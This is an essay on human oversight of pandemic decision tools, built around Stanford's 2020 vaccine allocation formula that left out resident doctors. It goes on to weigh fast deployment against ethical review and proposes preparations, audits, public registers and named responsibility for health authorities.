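In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital and medical school system, had to choose who would get its first 5,000 doses of vaccine. The initial list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who treat many of the patients on its wards. According to the University of Cambridge, an algorithm put people working from home ahead of staff on the COVID-19 wards.

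People had set the rule, and a Stanford manager who faced the protesters said ethicists and infectious-disease experts had worked on it for weeks. Eileen Guo and Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the formula gave employees points for age and for the number of infections in their job and department, among other things. Residents got fewer points because they were young. They also move between departments, so they had no fixed workplace to enter into the formula. The formula apparently did not distinguish between employees who caught the virus from patients and those who caught it at home.

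The formula used no machine learning, and anyone with the list could have found the fault by counting doses per occupation. If one resident in ten had qualified, the list would have included about 130 of them. Stanford's leaders knew of the error on a Tuesday and released the list uncorrected that Thursday, according to a letter from the chief residents reported by Caroline Chen for *ProPublica*. Residents protested the next day. Stanford apologised and promised to vaccinate them quickly.

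Software had not overruled anyone, although the manager blamed the algorithm in front of the residents. The committee had the knowledge and the time, and the leaders had the authority to stop the release, but nobody used that authority until the people left out complained. A law that applied only to AI might not have covered the formula. The process lacked a rule requiring somebody from each affected group to look at the result before it took effect.

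### Speed and ethics

There is a serious case for acting before every check is complete. When infections double every few days, a few weeks' delay can lead to deaths, and doses protect people only once they are used. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) accept that human review can delay urgent medical decisions. They propose matching the amount of oversight to the risk, with only monitoring for low-risk systems.

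*Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (Cave et al., *BMJ*, 2021) argues that ethical processes in a pandemic should be "accelerated, but not abandoned". Haste leaves less time to find faults, and wide use means each fault can harm more people. The paper gives the example of scores that predict deaths to help hospitals ration care. If such a score ignores lasting illness after COVID-19, doctors who follow it may leave some patients with damage that treatment could have prevented. A doctor who checks each prediction would not find this fault, because every prediction could be correct. Someone has to question whether predicting deaths is the right goal before the hospital uses the score.

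Leslie (2020), in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, offers a fuller programme in five steps:

1. Share data and methods openly, while protecting the people the data describe.
2. Consider the context, anticipate the effects, reflect on the purpose and involve those affected, then act on what this reveals.
3. Agree on ethical principles, so that people who disagree can discuss conflicts between them in the same terms.
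4. Earn trust through openness, accountability and consent.
5. Protect vulnerable groups and make sure that they share in the benefits.

Some of this can save time. If hospitals share scans early, developers can test a model on patients from several places and discover whether it relies on a shortcut before anyone uses it. Consultation and consent usually add time. Leslie claims that his steps would not add undue burdens, but offers no measurements. His principles also leave hard choices open. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (2021), Nyrup, one of Cave's co-authors, reports the criticism that general principles hide disagreements and give little help when values conflict. A hospital cannot tell from "protect the vulnerable" whether its first vaccine should go to a young doctor on a COVID-19 ward or an older colleague at home.

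Privacy advocates favoured contact-tracing apps that calculated risk on each phone without sending data to an authority, which also removed human contact tracers from the decision. Leslie objects that a tracer can take account of a wall between two people, or of a short meeting in an unventilated room that the app's thresholds would miss. A tracer can also explain the result and calm someone who is frightened. This is a good reason to offer a call from a tracer, but a weaker reason to collect everyone's contacts centrally, since a user could choose to phone the health service after an alert.

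Stanford's case supports Cave's position over both extremes. Weeks of expert discussion did not prevent the mistake, though a count that takes minutes would have revealed it. A short check by the right people, with a duty to act on what they found, would have been more useful than a longer process.

In September 2026 the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that public health systems cannot responsibly adopt industry-driven AI in its current state. *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, summarises their commentary. They warn that health chatbots may rely on preliminary or outdated evidence, and that vendors and agencies often play down the risks. They want general governance rules, plus testing and safeguards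 for each population, such as children, rural residents or people in prison.

The commentary offers arguments but no new measurement of harm, and its conclusion is too broad if it applies equally to every tool. A program that sorts outbreak news for an analyst does not need the same tests as a chatbot that advises a feverish parent. But an agency that waits for an epidemic before testing a chatbot with people who speak little English probably won't have time.

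### What authorities could prepare

Much of the work of approving an AI system does not depend on the disease. Cave and colleagues want authorities to decide before a crisis whom they will consult and how, so that the public can hold them to it. Authorities could also agree in advance which hospitals will supply test scans, who may see the data and what error rate would rule a system out. Suppose, for illustration, that finding hospitals takes 10 days, data agreements take 20 and the test itself takes 5. An authority that has completed the first two steps beforehand can decide in 5 days instead of 35, once there are enough confirmed cases of the new disease.

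Leslie proposes expiry dates so that exceptional tools are not kept after the pandemic. A date alone may achieve little. Israel's ministers, for example, renewed phone tracking almost automatically. A better rule would end the permission unless the authority publishes new evidence by that date, such as the share of wrong results in a random sample and the number of people for whom a reviewer or an appeal corrected a mistake. The authority should also delete data it no longer needs, because a stored record of everyone's movements can be misused even when the software is no longer in use.

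Public registers would let outsiders see which systems an authority uses and for what purpose. The AI Act creates an EU database for most of the uses in Annex III, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. A system that judges travellers' health risks could therefore be hidden from travellers. Some secrecy may be reasonable in criminal investigations, but it is harder to justify for a health measure, since knowing how a system chooses travellers for testing does little to help people avoid a test if some tests remain random.

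An independent auditor needs the reviewers' decisions as well as the software's results, and a way to determine which were right. She should be free to publish her findings without the vendor's consent. An audit that finishes after six months is too late for the first wave, so it makes sense to start with a small random sample in the first week and expand it later.

Finally, the authority can name the people responsible. It should name more than one, because different people control different parts of a system. For a vaccine formula, one person should answer for the choice of criteria, another for checking the list, and a third for releasing it, and each needs the power to refuse. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the warning that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure she could not prevent. At Stanford, by contrast, people who could have prevented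 the failure blamed a formula.
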